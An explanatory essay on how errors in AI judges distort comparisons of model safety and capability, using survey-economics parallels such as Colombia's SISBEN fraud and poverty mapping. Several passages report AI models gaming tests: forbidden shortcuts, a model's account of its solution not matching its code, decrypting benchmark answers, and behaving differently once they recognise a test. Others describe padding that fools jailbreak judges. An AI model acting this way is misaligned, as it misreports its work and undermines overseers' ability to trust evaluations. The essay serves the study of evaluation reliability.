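Differential error, where the judge errs at different rates on two models, can make the safer model look worse. If the judge has the same true-positive and false-positive rates on both, it multiplies the gap between their failure rates by Youden's J, which shrinks the gap but leaves the safer model ahead. Suppose instead that the false-positive rates differ. Model A gives harmful replies 20 percent of the time and model B 15 percent, and the judge catches 80 percent of harmful replies from either. But B often repeats a dangerous request before refusing it, so the judge wrongly flags 20 percent of B's acceptable replies and only 10 percent of A's. It then flags 24 percent of A's replies and 29 percent of B's, which reverses the order. Running the judge on more replies would make the testers more confident in the wrong order.

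Economists found the same problem in Tanzania, where recall questionnaires missed more consumption in illiterate households than in literate ones. Survey teams usually compare groups they already know about, but for AI testers every new model is a new group with its own writing style, and nobody has yet measured the judge's errors on it.

### Reusing one model's error rates for another

Testers can save labelling by measuring a judge's error rates on one model and reusing them in the Rogan–Gladen correction for others, provided the judge treats every model alike. Fiedler studied what happens when it doesn't. If testers correct a new model's score with error rates from an old model, the new model's failure rate will be off by

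$$\frac{\pi\,(t_{\text{new}}-t_{\text{old}})+(1-\pi)(f_{\text{new}}-f_{\text{old}})}{J_{\text{old}}}$$

where $\pi$ is the new model's true failure rate, and $t$ and $f$ are the judge's rates as before. The top line is the change in the flagged share that comes purely from the judge treating the new model differently. Dividing by J magnifies it. For the model that learned to add warnings without becoming safer, a J of 0.85 turned a false gain of 6 points into 7. With a J of 0.3 it would be 20 points.

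Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates can't fix a reversed ranking either. The correction subtracts the same number from both scores and divides both by the same J, so the gap grows but keeps its sign. In the first example, using model A's error rates for both models would widen B's apparent disadvantage from 5 points to 7.

Whether the correction helps depends on how far apart the models really are. Suppose J is 0.7 and the difference in the judge's errors between the two models lowers the new model's flagged share by one point. If the new model is really 10 points safer, the raw gap is 8 points and the corrected gap is 11.4, so the correction reduces the error from 2 points to 1.4. If the new model is only 2 points safer, the raw gap is 2.4 points and the corrected gap is 3.4, so the correction increases the error from 0.4 points to 1.4. Developers often compare successive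 versions of a model that differ only slightly, and the correction is most likely to increase the error in those comparisons.

Fiedler simulated two models, one 5 points more accurate than the other, and the shared correction went from helpful to harmful as the gap between the judge's J on each model grew. J was 0.3 on the weaker model, and Fiedler raised it step by step on the stronger one. Once J was 0.3 higher on the stronger model, the shared correction was further from the truth than the raw score, and its intervals contained the truth less often. Fiedler measures accuracy, so a "positive" there is a correct answer rather than a failure, but swapping the two leaves J unchanged.

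If two models have true accuracies of 70 and 75 percent and J is 0.3 on both, the raw gap is 1.5 points, and dividing by 0.3 gives the correct gap of 5 points. If J is 0.6 on the stronger model only, the raw gap is 9 points, and dividing by 0.3 gives 30. PPI++, which used labels from each model, stayed fairly stable throughout the simulation.

### A reversed comparison in biology

Fiedler then compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The judges read each model's reasoning, with the final answer letter removed, and decided whether it led to the right answer. The answer key gave the true accuracy. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.18 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.53 on Qwen 2.5's.

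| Method | Gemma 3's lead in accuracy (points) | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 | – |
| Raw judge score | −11.5 | −16.5 to −6.3 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −21.8 | −34.1 to −11.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −6.6 | −64.1 to +34.6 |
| PPI++, separate labels, same total number | +13.7 | +4.2 to +22.4 |
| PPI++, separate labels, twice as many | +13.3 | +8.2 to +18.5 |

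The raw scores put the wrong model ahead, and applying the same correction to both models nearly doubled the error. This happened mainly because the judge accepted 97.5 percent of Qwen's correct answers but only 75 percent of Gemma's. The judge had to assess whether the reasoning was sufficient, so it may have rejected answers where Gemma chose the right option after an incomplete argument.

Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident mistake, but with a J of 0.18 the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the lead with both judges. Both judges relied on the same labelled questions, so an unlucky draw may explain part of the overstatement.

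Fiedler recommends comparing J between the models before using the same error rates for both. In biology this would have clearly revealed the problem, because J differed by 0.35, with an interval from 0.19 to 0.51. It would have missed the problem in mathematics, where the same judge had a J of 0.64 on one model and 0.67 on the other, a difference that chance could easily explain. The models' true accuracies in mathematics were 0.3 points apart, yet the raw score put Gemma 3.8 points behind and the shared correction put it 5.7 points behind, with both intervals excluding zero.

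Equal Js are also not enough, because both of a judge's rates can shift by the same amount from one model to another, leaving J unchanged. If a judge flags 90 percent of one model's unsafe replies and 20 percent of its safe ones, but 80 and 10 percent of another's, J is 0.7 for both. Yet when the two models are equally safe, the judge flags 10 percentage points more of the first model's replies. Something similar happened on the engineering questions. The other judge, Mistral Large, accepted 36 percent of Gemma's wrong answers and 20 percent of Qwen's, a clear difference, although the interval for the difference in J included zero. Gemma's true lead was 1.2 points, but it was 9.3 in the raw scores and 20.8 after the shared correction. Testers should therefore compare each of the judge's two error rates across models, as well as J.

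### Successive versions of the same agent

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, studied a case closer to the decisions developers make than small open models in a multiple-choice test. The study used 35 public versions of a coding agent on 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened subset of SWE-bench. Three recent judges, including GPT-6 Sol, read each proposed fix and decided whether it solved the problem, and Li compared their verdicts with the unit test results. The 35 versions included 20 pairs in which one was a successor or variant of the other, which gave 60 comparisons across the three judges.

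The raw judge scores missed the tested difference between versions by 3.8 points on average. When Li corrected the new version's score with error rates from the old one, the average miss rose to 19.5 points, and the correction made the estimate worse in 59 of the 60 comparisons. Some of this would have happened even if the judges had the same error rates on both versions, because their typical J was only 0.19 to 0.38. In Li's simulations of such judges, the correction multiplied the error by 1.7 on average, compared with 5.2 for the real judges.

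On the same tasks, the judges also accepted failed fixes from the better half of the agents 21 to 26 points more often than those from the worse half. The same thing happened with eight versions of a second coding agent. A judge like this tends to exaggerate progress because it accepts a larger share of a better agent's failed fixes. In one pair of versions, the new version scored 0.4 points lower than the old one on the tests, but two of the judges scored it 8.0 and 9.6 points higher, with intervals that excluded zero.

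Another possible explanation is that unit tests sometimes reject good fixes. If strong agents write more good fixes that the tests reject, the judges might be right and the tests wrong. Li had another AI model review a sample of fixes, with the developers' own fix for reference. It disagreed with the test result for 23 percent of the failed fixes that most judges had accepted, but no more often for strong agents than for weak ones. This makes the explanation less likely, though the reviewing model could make the same mistakes as the judges, and no human has yet checked the sample.

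If more capable models' harmful replies are also harder to recognize, judges will make new models look safer than they are. Li's data concern faulty code, so applying them to harmful replies is a guess, but testers have good reason to check for this effect.

The judges still got the overall ranking of the 35 agents roughly right, but they made mistakes on close pairs. In 8 of the 60 comparisons, a judge declared an improvement that the tests could not establish. *GAUGE* (2026), a study of customer-service agents, similarly found that the best single judge put the wrong agent ahead in 27 of 87 nearly equal pairs. Averaging four judges gave exactly the same error rate, because they tended to get the same pairs wrong.

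A judge can also reverse a large gap if it applies a different standard from the tester's. Li had judges read conversations in which two AI agents served retail customers. The benchmark checks whether the customer's records end up correct, and on that measure GPT-4o scored 9 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One of the judges, GPT-6 Sol, scored GPT-4o 17.8 points above Claude. The written policy forbade agents from using a tool and messaging the customer in the same turn. Claude did this in every conversation and GPT-4o did it much less, and the judge cited the rule in nearly a third of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations. The judge was arguably right about the policy, but it was measuring compliance with every rule, while the benchmark measured outcomes. The developer has to decide which of these matters before anyone can call either result an error.

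### Two audits of safety judges

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) examined judges in tests of whether attacks can get round a model's refusals, which is where safety testers use judges most. The researchers used 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, five attack methods and four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. People labelled 6,642 of the replies on a five-point scale, and the researchers compared these labels with the verdicts of four safety judges. They computed accuracy on 2,746 of the replies, chosen so that half were harmful for every combination of model and attack, which means random guessing would score 50 percent.

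Most scores were not much higher. HarmBench's own classifier correctly judged 45 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to plain requests and 58 percent of a larger Gemma model's. Smaller models' replies were slightly harder to judge than larger models'. Another judge, JailJudge, had a 0.48 to 0.64 chance of scoring a random harmful reply from Llama above a random acceptable one, depending on the attack method. Guessing would give 0.5. Accuracy also differed between topics, and averaged 70 percent on the 41 requests that the judges handled best.

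These figures come from an unusually hard set of replies. To save effort, Schwinn and colleagues ran a first judge, StrongREJECT, over everything and had people label only the replies it flagged. That removed the plain refusals, which any judge gets right. On a balanced set of this kind, StrongREJECT would score exactly 50 percent however good it was, because it had flagged every reply. A score near 50 percent may therefore mean that the other judges wrongly flag the same replies as StrongREJECT did, not that they do no better than chance in general. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, found that the same HarmBench classifier matched human labels on 90 percent of a more ordinary set of replies.

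People read only the replies that the first judge flagged, so we can calculate its *precision*, the share of flagged replies that are really harmful, but not how many failures it missed. People rated 1,437 of the 6,642 replies harmful, which is 22 percent. (The paper's text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies, giving 78 percent as harmful.) Suppose the judge flags 200 of 1,000 replies and 44 of those are harmful. The failure rate is 4.4 percent if none of the other 800 is harmful, but 8.4 percent if one in twenty is.

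Gao's audit can measure missed failures, and therefore recall (the true-positive rate), because people labelled all 596 replies regardless of any judge's verdict. Gao compared the HarmBench classifier with three small general-purpose models instructed to act as judges. The published counts imply that about 270 of the replies, or 45 percent, were harmful, which lets us calculate the failure rate each judge would have reported.

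| Judge | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Failure rate reported (%) | Rate scaled by precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97 | 84 | 53 | 44 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65 | 81 | 36 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17 | 94 | 8 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6 | 89 | 3 | 3 |

A tester who changed judges between two models could produce almost any result. The three general-purpose judges are old and small, and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so better judges should miss much less. The HarmBench classifier also had an advantage, since its makers built this set of replies to validate it.

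Gao also added harmless wording around harmful replies that the general-purpose judges had caught. This changed the judges' verdict in 57 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the judge. Models differ in how much of this padding they write unprompted, and these judges would rate a model that writes a lot of it as safer.

### Precision depends on how common failures are

Both audits advise testers to multiply the reported failure rate by the judge's precision. Schwinn and colleagues did this for each attack method on one model, and the attack that had looked most successful became the least successful. Multiplying by precision removes false alarms, but the product is the share of replies that are both flagged and harmful, $t\pi$, which equals the true failure rate only if the judge misses no harmful replies. In the last column of the table, the correction works well for the HarmBench classifier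 but does almost nothing for the two Qwen judges, whose problem is missed failures. Gao acknowledges that the correction can't fix low recall.

Precision has a further weakness when testers carry it from one model to another. It depends on the failure rate as well as on the judge:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{t\pi}{t\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

A judge that catches 90 percent of harmful replies and wrongly flags 10 percent of acceptable ones will have different precision on models that produce harmful replies at different rates. If half of a model's replies are harmful, the judge correctly flags 45 of every 100 replies and wrongly flags 5, so its precision is 90 percent. If 5 percent are harmful, it correctly flags 4.5 and wrongly flags 9.5, so its precision is 32 percent.

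Now suppose a developer measures a precision of 90 percent on an old model and applies it to a new one whose true failure rate is 5 percent. The judge flags 14 percent of the new model's replies, and multiplying that by the precision gives 12.6 percent, two and a half times the true rate. Rogan–Gladen would give the correct 5 percent here, but neither method can reuse the old model's measurements when $t$ and $f$ change as well. Testers who want to scale by precision need to measure it separately for each model and each attack, which gives them most of the labels they need for a better correction.

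### Checking a comparison

The safest way to compare two models is to have people label both models' replies to the same random sample of requests, then use each model's trusted labels to correct its score with PPI++. For the model that learned to add warnings, suppose people labelled both versions' replies to 500 requests and the judge scored many thousands more. The corrected gain would typically be close to zero, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 4 points. Reporting the raw gain of 6 points beside the corrected one shows readers how much of the raw gain came from the judge's errors.

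The same labels can be used to estimate how differently the judge treats the two models. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) does this with a regression that predicts each score from the grader, the model that wrote the reply, and a term for the combination of the two. If the judge scores one model a point above the human graders and another model two points above, the combination term measures the extra point. The paper's examples use simulated data, but the method is standard statistics and gives an interval for how much the judge favours one model over the other.

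For yes/no verdicts, testers should report both error rates and J for each model, with intervals, which will often be wide. With 100 harmful replies from each model and a true-positive rate near 80 percent, the difference between two models' true-positive rates has a margin of error of about 11 points. If one reply in ten is harmful, testers need to label about 1,000 randomly chosen replies per model to find 100 harmful ones. Comparing error rates can therefore reveal a judge that errs very differently on different models, but it will rarely prove that the same error rates can safely be used for all of them.

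Some researchers try to make the judge's errors more even across models. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) adjusts a judge's confidence for many groups of answers at once, such as answers from the judge's own family of models, and reports less bias and better predictions on tests where judges choose between two answers. A new model whose answers are unlike those of earlier models could still fall outside the groups the method has learned, so it would need fresh labels too.

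How much the judge reduces the labelling needed depends on which models are compared. Two versions of a model mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so only the few tasks where they differ show which is better. In Li's data, the judges were also less accurate on those tasks. With 80 labelled pairs of coding results, adding the judge's verdicts through PPI++ narrowed the confidence interval by only about 5 percent.

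Li also gives a rough idea of how many labels testers need. Suppose two versions get different results on a quarter of tasks and their true success rates are 5 points apart. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that gap on future tasks, testers would need labels for about 778 pairs without a judge. They would need about 613 with a judge as informative as those in Li's test of web-browsing agents, and about 740 with one of the coding judges. A team that can label only 200 pairs can't reliably detect a gap this small, and it may be better off reporting that it can't tell the versions apart. In *GAUGE*, having the judges decline to rank pairs whose gap was within sampling noise reduced their error rate on the remaining pairs from 31 to 15 percent.

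## Handling labels that respond to being used

The corrections so far assume that a questionnaire or a judge makes the same errors before and after someone starts acting on its results. This assumption often fails once people, or the models under test, can gain from a particular label. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites an example from Indonesia, where officials added a question about flat-screen televisions to a census and people then under-reported owning one by 16 percent in a follow-up survey.

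### Eligibility scores in Colombia

In the 1990s Colombia's government built a register of the poor called SISBEN. Local officials interviewed households about housing, utilities, schooling, income and family members, and a formula turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families with a score of 47 or less qualified for subsidized health insurance. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) studied records collected between 1994 and 2003 on about 18 million people in urban areas.

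At first many people thought that an interview was enough to qualify, and local politicians held more interviews before elections. Some time after July 1997, the central government gave municipal officials the scoring formula. From 1998, far more people scored just below 47 than just above it, and the gap grew over the following years. Camacho and Conover applied the formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, whose respondents had nothing to gain from a low score, and found no such gap. In the published version (2011), they call the earlier timing of interviews strategic and the later changes to scores corrupt.

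The false information was mostly in the recorded answers, so checking the arithmetic would not have exposed the fraud. When Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from those answers, most matched the original scores and the jump was still there. They found about 415,000 people in places and months where suspiciously many families had almost identical answers. Of these people, 97 percent scored below the cut-off, compared with half of the respondents in the 1993 survey. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day, all with a score of 31.

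By a rough calculation, about three million people had false scores, at a cost of about 7 percent of the health and social security budget. The jump was larger where mayoral elections were closer, which suggests politicians traded eligibility for votes.

A validation sample from 1996 could not have corrected the scores from 1999, because the new errors nearly all ran in one direction and depended on where the cut-off was. The government wrote a new questionnaire for a second register, begun in 2003, and kept the formula secret. Secrecy did not end the problem. Camacho and Conover cite a 2008 study that documents manipulation by individuals in the second register.

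### Pricing manipulation into the rule

Another approach is to design a rule that still works when everyone knows it. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested such rules on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Their app recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, as the apps of Kenyan digital lenders do, and gave each participant a randomly chosen task every week. In some weeks it paid everyone the same, to show how people normally used their phones. In others it paid for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call, to show how easily people could change it. In the final stage it offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app guessed that the user had a certain trait, such as a high income. Some participants saw only the offer, while others also saw the formula and a calculator for trying it out. One disclosed formula,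 given in an online appendix (Björkegren and colleagues, 2026), paid 200 shillings, minus 1 for every ten texts sent, minus 1 for every ten evening texts, plus 5 for every ten calls made.

To see how their estimator works, suppose a rule pays $\beta$ for each unit of some behaviour. A person who would normally do $x_0$ units can do $x$ instead, at a cost of $\frac{c}{2}(x-x_0)^2$. Each extra unit earns $\beta$ and costs $c(x-x_0)$, so the person stops at

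$$x = x_0 + \frac{\beta}{c}$$

The usual method chooses the rule that best fits people's normal behaviour. Björkegren and colleagues instead choose the rule that best fits the behaviour it will cause. If $y_i$ is the payment that person $i$ ought to get, they minimize the average of

$$\left[\,y_i - \alpha - \beta\left(x_{0i} + \frac{\beta}{c_i}\right)\right]^2$$

Manipulation does damage when $c$ differs between people, because some people are then paid more just for being better at gaming the rule. If $c$ were the same for everyone, manipulation would raise all payments equally, and a lower $\alpha$ would cancel it. Suppose the right payment equals $x_0$, which has a variance of 1, and $1/c$ has a variance of 0.5 and is unrelated to $x_0$. The average squared error is then $(1-\beta)^2 + 0.5\beta^4$. The usual method sets $\beta$ to 1, which gives no error on the old data but an error of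 0.5 in use. The best weight is 0.68, which gives an error of 0.10 on the old data and 0.21 in use, so an evaluator who compared the two rules on the old data would pick the one that does worse in use.

In Nairobi, payment affected the number of texts people sent 49 times as strongly as it affected the number of people they called during working hours. The standard rule for income deducted 0.40 cents per text because high earners sent fewer. The robust rule deducted 0.11 cents and shifted some of the weight to evening texts, which were harder to manipulate. The table shows the typical gap, across all traits, between what each kind of rule paid and what it should have paid.

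| Rule | Normal behaviour | Offer made, formula hidden | Offer made, formula shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.66 | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.74 | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Showing people the formula raised error by 23 percent under the standard rule, but switching to the robust rule at the same time limited the increase to 9.3 percent. The robust rule's advantage was clear across all traits combined, but for income alone it could easily have been chance. Phone use was also a weak predictor of income to begin with, explaining only about 3 percent of the variation. The model of manipulation greatly overestimated the effect of showing people the formula, predicting that the standard rule's error would rise to $7.78.

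Companies more often respond to manipulation by retraining their rules on recent data. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a case, chosen to show how badly retraining can fail, in which the retrained rules alternated between relying heavily on an easily gamed behaviour and almost ignoring it. Each new rule fitted its training data well, but its average squared error in use was always above 1,000, compared with 7 for the robust rule.

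### Keeping the output that the judge picks

An AI judge's errors can build up even if the model under test never adapts, because testers often search through many replies for the one that matters. To find out whether an attack can break a model's refusals, they may try 100 wordings of each request and count the request as broken if the judge flags any of the replies. If the judge wrongly flags acceptable replies at a rate $f$ and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in $N$ acceptable replies is

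$$1-(1-f)^N$$

If a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of acceptable replies, and its errors are independent, a request tried 100 times has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one false flag. Suppose a test has 200 requests, the model gives harmful replies to only 10 of them, and the judge catches all 10. About 120 of the other 190 requests will get a false flag, so the testers will report that 65 percent of requests were broken when the true figure is 5 percent. A validation sample drawn from all the replies would make this judge look excellent, because it is wrong about only 1 percent of the acceptable ones.

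Real errors are rarely independent, which usually makes the problem smaller. Suppose all of the judge's false flags came from a tenth of the requests, and it was wrong 10 percent of the time on those. Its average error rate would still be 1 percent, but no more than that tenth of the requests would get a false flag, however many wordings the testers tried.

Searching for a reply that passes the judge makes it more likely that a harmful one will pass. If a judge catches 95 percent of harmful replies and an attacker generates 20 versions of one, the chance that at least one gets through is 64 percent, assuming independent errors. Searching also inflates numerical scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 replies will typically score about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. If the judge's reliability is 0.5 and its errors are classical, on average only half of that lead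 is real and the rest is measurement error.

Testers can correct for selection by drawing the validation sample after selection, from the replies they kept. In the test with 200 requests, people who read a random sample of the replies behind the 130 "broken" verdicts would find that about nine in ten were false flags. Developers who choose the best of several model versions by judge score should also retest the winner on new requests, because part of its lead was probably luck.

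### Training a model against its judge

Developers can also use a judge's verdicts as a reward in training, which changes what the model writes. Suppose they do this with the earlier judge, which catches 80 percent of harmful replies and wrongly flags 10 percent of acceptable ones, and a model whose replies are harmful 20 percent of the time. Before training, the judge flags 24 of every 100 replies and passes 76, including 4 harmful ones. If training stops the model from writing anything the judge would flag and leaves the mix of other replies unchanged, the true failure rate falls from 20 percent to 4/76, or 5.3 percent. The model is safer, but the judge now misses every harmful reply, so the failure rate it measures is zero.

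Corrections based on the old validation sample give impossible estimates of −14 percent with Rogan–Gladen and −4 percent with prediction-powered inference. In a fresh random sample of 500 replies, people would find about 26 harmful ones, and prediction-powered inference would again be right on average. But all of the information would come from the human labels, because the judge no longer distinguishes harmful replies from acceptable ones.

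Real training could have worse results than this example. If developers also reward helpfulness, a harmful reply that the judge fails to flag may receive a higher reward than a refusal, and training will make such replies more common.

Hiding the judge's instructions from the model is unlikely to help much. In Nairobi, participants who couldn't see the formula often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction, but they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report about a fraudster who spent months working out a lender's formula with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day. A model in training gets feedback on far more attempts than the fraudster did.

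Keeping a second judge out of training is more promising. Developers should use it only to measure the result, because choosing between training runs by its scores would gradually select for its errors too. The second judge also needs to make different mistakes from the first. Such judges may be hard to find, since Kim and colleagues found that AI models often choose the same wrong answers.

The Kenyan method could help developers build a judge that is harder to game. They could reward a model for changing one feature of its replies at a time, such as length or the number of warnings, and measure how much each change moves the judge's score. They would then reduce the judge's reliance on features that a model can easily change without making the reply less harmful. This would be harder than in Kenya, where each rule used at most three behaviours, because a judge reads free text and a model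 may find an untested way to influence it.

Fresh labels are useful only if the people making them aren't fooled too. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice describes checking whether Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had taken forbidden shortcuts. At first the automated grader seemed to be flagging honest work, but a closer look showed that the model's description of its solution did not match its code.

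### When the model recognizes the test

A score can be misleading even when every label is right, because the model may behave differently in a test than in deployment. Suppose 1 percent of a model's replies are harmful in a test and 5 percent in deployment. A validation sample from the test will confirm the 1 percent, and a larger or more recent one will only make the testers more confident in it. The true value differs between the test and deployment, whereas when measurement stability fails, the link between the signal and the true value changes.

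Capability tests can go wrong in a similar way. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognized a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers. A correct answer found this way isn't evidence that the model can search the web well. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in a set of hacking tests sometimes used shortcuts, including prohibited ones. A success on these tests may therefore not show the skill they were meant to measure.

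Models now often recognize when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card, or report, that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos 5.2. In a large minority of the test conversations, readings of the model's internal activity linked its awareness of being tested to a choice it made, and this was more common than in earlier models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American models within months.

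A model may recognize a test without saying so, so counting how often it mentions being tested is not enough to measure its awareness. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* found that a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 showed less unprompted awareness of being tested than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but both could tell tests from deployment when asked. Testers therefore can't fix the score by dropping the conversations in which the model mentions a test. Those conversations may also contain the most blatant requests, in which case the remaining ones would be unrepresentative.

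Testers also cannot assume that a model will look safer when it recognizes a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how OpenAI's agents handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed its performance substantially, for better or worse depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

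peralice found a large effect in the other direction, in a quick experiment on one task. Adding a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of forbidden shortcuts from 34 to 7 percent. The previous version, Fable 5.1, went only from 57 to 53 percent. The two studies may be compatible, because a line that mentions "agent behaviour" also hints at what the test is for. A small change after such a line is hard to interpret in any case, since a model that has already recognized the test learns little from being told.

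To measure the gap, testers need trusted labels from both deployment and the test. Camacho and Conover could make a similar comparison in Colombia, between official scores and surveys that had no effect on anyone's benefits. Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI is starting to directly track the gap between tests and real use. But an unreleased model has no real use to sample. Developers could assume that its gap will match the previous model's, although the difference between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 suggests that the gap can change a great deal from one version to the next.

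## Deciding against a threshold: aid eligibility and safety certification

Governments use poverty maps to decide which places get aid, and AI developers use safety tests to decide whether to release a model. Both compare an estimate with a threshold, so an error does harm only if it puts a place or a model on the wrong side. A map can be accurate on average and still put many places on the wrong side of the threshold.

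Pettersson and colleagues' map of Africa has an R-squared of 0.75, yet its median 90 percent interval is 28.7 points wide on a 100-point index. They set a poverty line at 20 points and classified each surveyed neighbourhood by the model's single best prediction. The model missed 20 percent of the neighbourhoods that the survey put below the line and wrongly flagged 13 percent of the others as poor. These rates and the overall error rate of 15.7 percent imply that about 35 percent of the neighbourhoods were poor. If a programme paid every flagged neighbourhood the same amount, 23 percent of the money would go to neighbourhoods above the line.

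### Conformal prediction

The model can also predict a range for each neighbourhood, from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the wealth it expects there. These ranges should contain the surveyed wealth 90 percent of the time, but in tests they contained it only 79.5 percent of the time. *Conformal prediction* corrects such ranges using labelled neighbourhoods that the model has never seen. If the model predicts a range from $L_i$ to $U_i$ for neighbourhood $i$, and the survey records $G_i$, the size of the miss is

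$$s_i = \max\{L_i - G_i,\; G_i - U_i\}$$

The miss is positive if the label falls outside the range and negative if it falls inside. Suppose there are 199 of these calibration neighbourhoods. The analyst sorts their misses from smallest to largest and takes the 180th. If that miss is 4 points, she widens every range by 4 points at both ends. A new neighbourhood's miss is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the order, so there is at least a 90 percent chance that it is no larger than 4 points, which means the widened range contains the label.

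The argument works for any model, though a bad one will produce very wide ranges. It requires the new neighbourhood to be *exchangeable* with the calibration neighbourhoods, which roughly means all of them could have come from the same random draw. In the African data, the corrected ranges contained the surveyed wealth 90.0 percent of the time.

An official could classify a neighbourhood only when its whole range lies on one side of the line, and leave the rest undecided. With ordinary conformal ranges, this rule is more cautious than necessary. The ranges are calibrated to limit misses in both directions, but a poor neighbourhood can be wrongly cleared only if the lower end of its range is too high. Pettersson and colleagues therefore calibrate the two ends separately, a method they call *conformalized thresholding*. They take the calibration neighbourhoods with labels below the line and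 find how high the lower end must be for no more than 5 percent of them to be cleared. They then calibrate the upper end in the same way, using neighbourhoods above the line that the first step did not clear.

| Rule | Poor places wrongly cleared (%) | Other places wrongly flagged (%) | Places decided (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best prediction | 20.1 | 13.3 | 100 |
| Uncorrected ranges | 2.7 | 0.4 | 46.5 |
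| Ordinary conformal ranges | 0.9 | 0.0 | 34.0 |
| Conformalized thresholding | 5.0 | 5.0 | 69.3 |

The 5 percent error rates include undecided places in the total. Among the places the method classified, about 7 percent were on the wrong side of the threshold.

### Surveying only the uncertain places

The other 31 percent of neighbourhoods still need a decision. In an extension called SAFE (Screen And Follow up with Error control), officials first set the largest share of eligible neighbourhoods they are willing to leave without aid. The method withholds aid from places classified with confidence as above the line, pays those classified with confidence as below it, and sends interviewers to the rest. Paying without a survey wastes some money on ineligible places, but surveys use money that could have gone to recipients. SAFE therefore tests different settings on the calibration data and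 uses the one that leaves the most aid per eligible neighbourhood.

Pettersson and colleagues simulated this in 17 African countries, using a model trained only on other countries and counting the poorest quarter of neighbourhoods as eligible. On average, SAFE delivered more aid per eligible neighbourhood than paying everyone, surveying everyone or using ordinary conformal ranges. This held for every limit they set on the share of eligible neighbourhoods the programme could miss, from none to 30 percent.

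The size of this advantage depends on what surveys cost relative to the budget. In the simulation, surveying a neighbourhood costs 100 and the budget is 100 per neighbourhood, so surveying everywhere would leave nothing for aid. Dividing the budget equally would give each neighbourhood 100, while an official who already knew which were eligible could give each of those 400. With a budget ten times as large, surveying everywhere would leave 3,600 for each eligible neighbourhood, out of a possible 4,000, so a better method could add at most 11 percent.

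*What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) suggests that many programmes are closer to the second case, because collecting eligibility data is cheap compared with the transfers. In its simulations for Togo, choosing recipients from satellite data alone cut the cost of reaching a 1 percent poverty rate by 24 percent compared with paying everyone equally. But using satellite data cost 18 percent more than using survey data, before counting the cost of the questionnaire.

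SAFE also treats a neighbourhood just below the line and a destitute one as equally eligible. A programme could instead pay more to poorer households, but then errors in the estimates become errors in the payments. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) proposes adjusting each estimate for its precision before setting the payment. If two households both appear to be $1 a day below the poverty line but one estimate is much noisier, the method moves the noisier estimate further toward a typical value.

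### What the guarantee covers when labels are noisy

Conformal prediction guarantees how often its ranges contain the labels, which here are averages over a sample of households. How often the ranges contain the true values depends on the kind of label error. Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, tested this with photographs that about 200 people had rated for beauty. They calibrated a model's ranges on the average of ten ratings per photograph, then checked them against the average of all the ratings. The ranges contained the full average more often than promised. Random noise moves labels away from the predictions, so calibration makes the ranges wider than necessary.

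Mean-reverting error makes the ranges too narrow instead. In simulations that moved the labels up to halfway toward the average, the ranges contained the true value less often than the stated rate. Errors in one direction also reduced coverage when the model was trained on the same faulty labels. Economists have good reason to suspect both errors in household surveys, although Einbinder and colleagues describe conformal prediction as safe with noisy labels except in unusual cases.

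Conformalized thresholding needs a separate check, because label errors also move neighbourhoods from one calibration group to the other. If the noise is unrelated to anything visible in the images, and the survey puts at least as many neighbourhoods below the poverty line as are really there, the limit on wrongly cleared neighbourhoods still holds for the truly poor ones. This is because neighbourhoods wrongly counted as poor tend to look richer from space, which makes the threshold for clearing any neighbourhood stricter. Classical error usually puts extra neighbourhoods below the line when the line is in the lower tail of the distribution.

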